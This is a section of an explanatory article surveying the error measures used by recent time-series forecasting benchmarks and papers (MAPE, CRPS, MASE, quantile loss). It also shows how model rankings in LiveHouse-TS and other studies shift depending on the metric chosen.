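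### What forecasting benchmarks use in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks for general forecasting models mostly avoid MAPE. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the measures used by twelve benchmarks. Of the seven dated 2025 or 2026, four use the CRPS and a fifth, fev-bench, uses the scaled quantile loss. The other two score only point forecasts, using absolute, squared or scaled errors. LiveHouse-TS itself is the only one of the seven that includes MAPE, and only for quantities that stay away from zero.

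GIFT-Eval, a benchmark from Salesforce, has moved away from MAPE. It launched with MAPE for point forecasts and the CRPS for distributions, both relative to a seasonal naive forecast (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024, *GIFT-Eval*). The two scores could disagree widely. On data about nature, the automatic Theta method's MAPE was 5.15 times that of the naive forecast, but its CRPS was only 1.03 times as high. The leaderboard's code history records a change to MASE, and *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) lists the benchmark's measures as MASE and the CRPS. Result files on Hugging Face have still included a MAPE column.

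Papers on the newest models report the same kinds of score. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares its model with 28 others on fev-bench using scaled quantile loss and MASE. *TimeRSI* (2026) uses those two scores along with weighted quantile loss and WAPE, which both divide by the total of the actual values. Its method ranks first on all four scores.

MAPE is still in use. Synthefy's *MUSEval Leaderboard*, which covers 83 datasets, ranks models by how often they achieve the lowest MAPE. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) predict whole distributions of quantities such as Airbnb prices from text. They report MAPE, WAPE and symmetric MAPE alongside a skill score based on the CRPS. In one comparison, the new method had a slightly lower MAPE than the older one (26.56% against 26.64%) but a slightly worse CRPS skill score (0.47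 against 0.48).

The disagreements in LiveHouse-TS are much larger. Wen and colleagues ranked twelve methods on ten live data sources. By average rank, TimesFM-2.5 was first on root mean squared error, second on MAPE and ninth on the CRPS. Toto-1.0 was last on root mean squared error, fifth on MAPE and second on the CRPS. The benchmark scores the mean of each forecast distribution on squared error and the median on MAPE, so a model can still improve its MAPE by forecasting too low.
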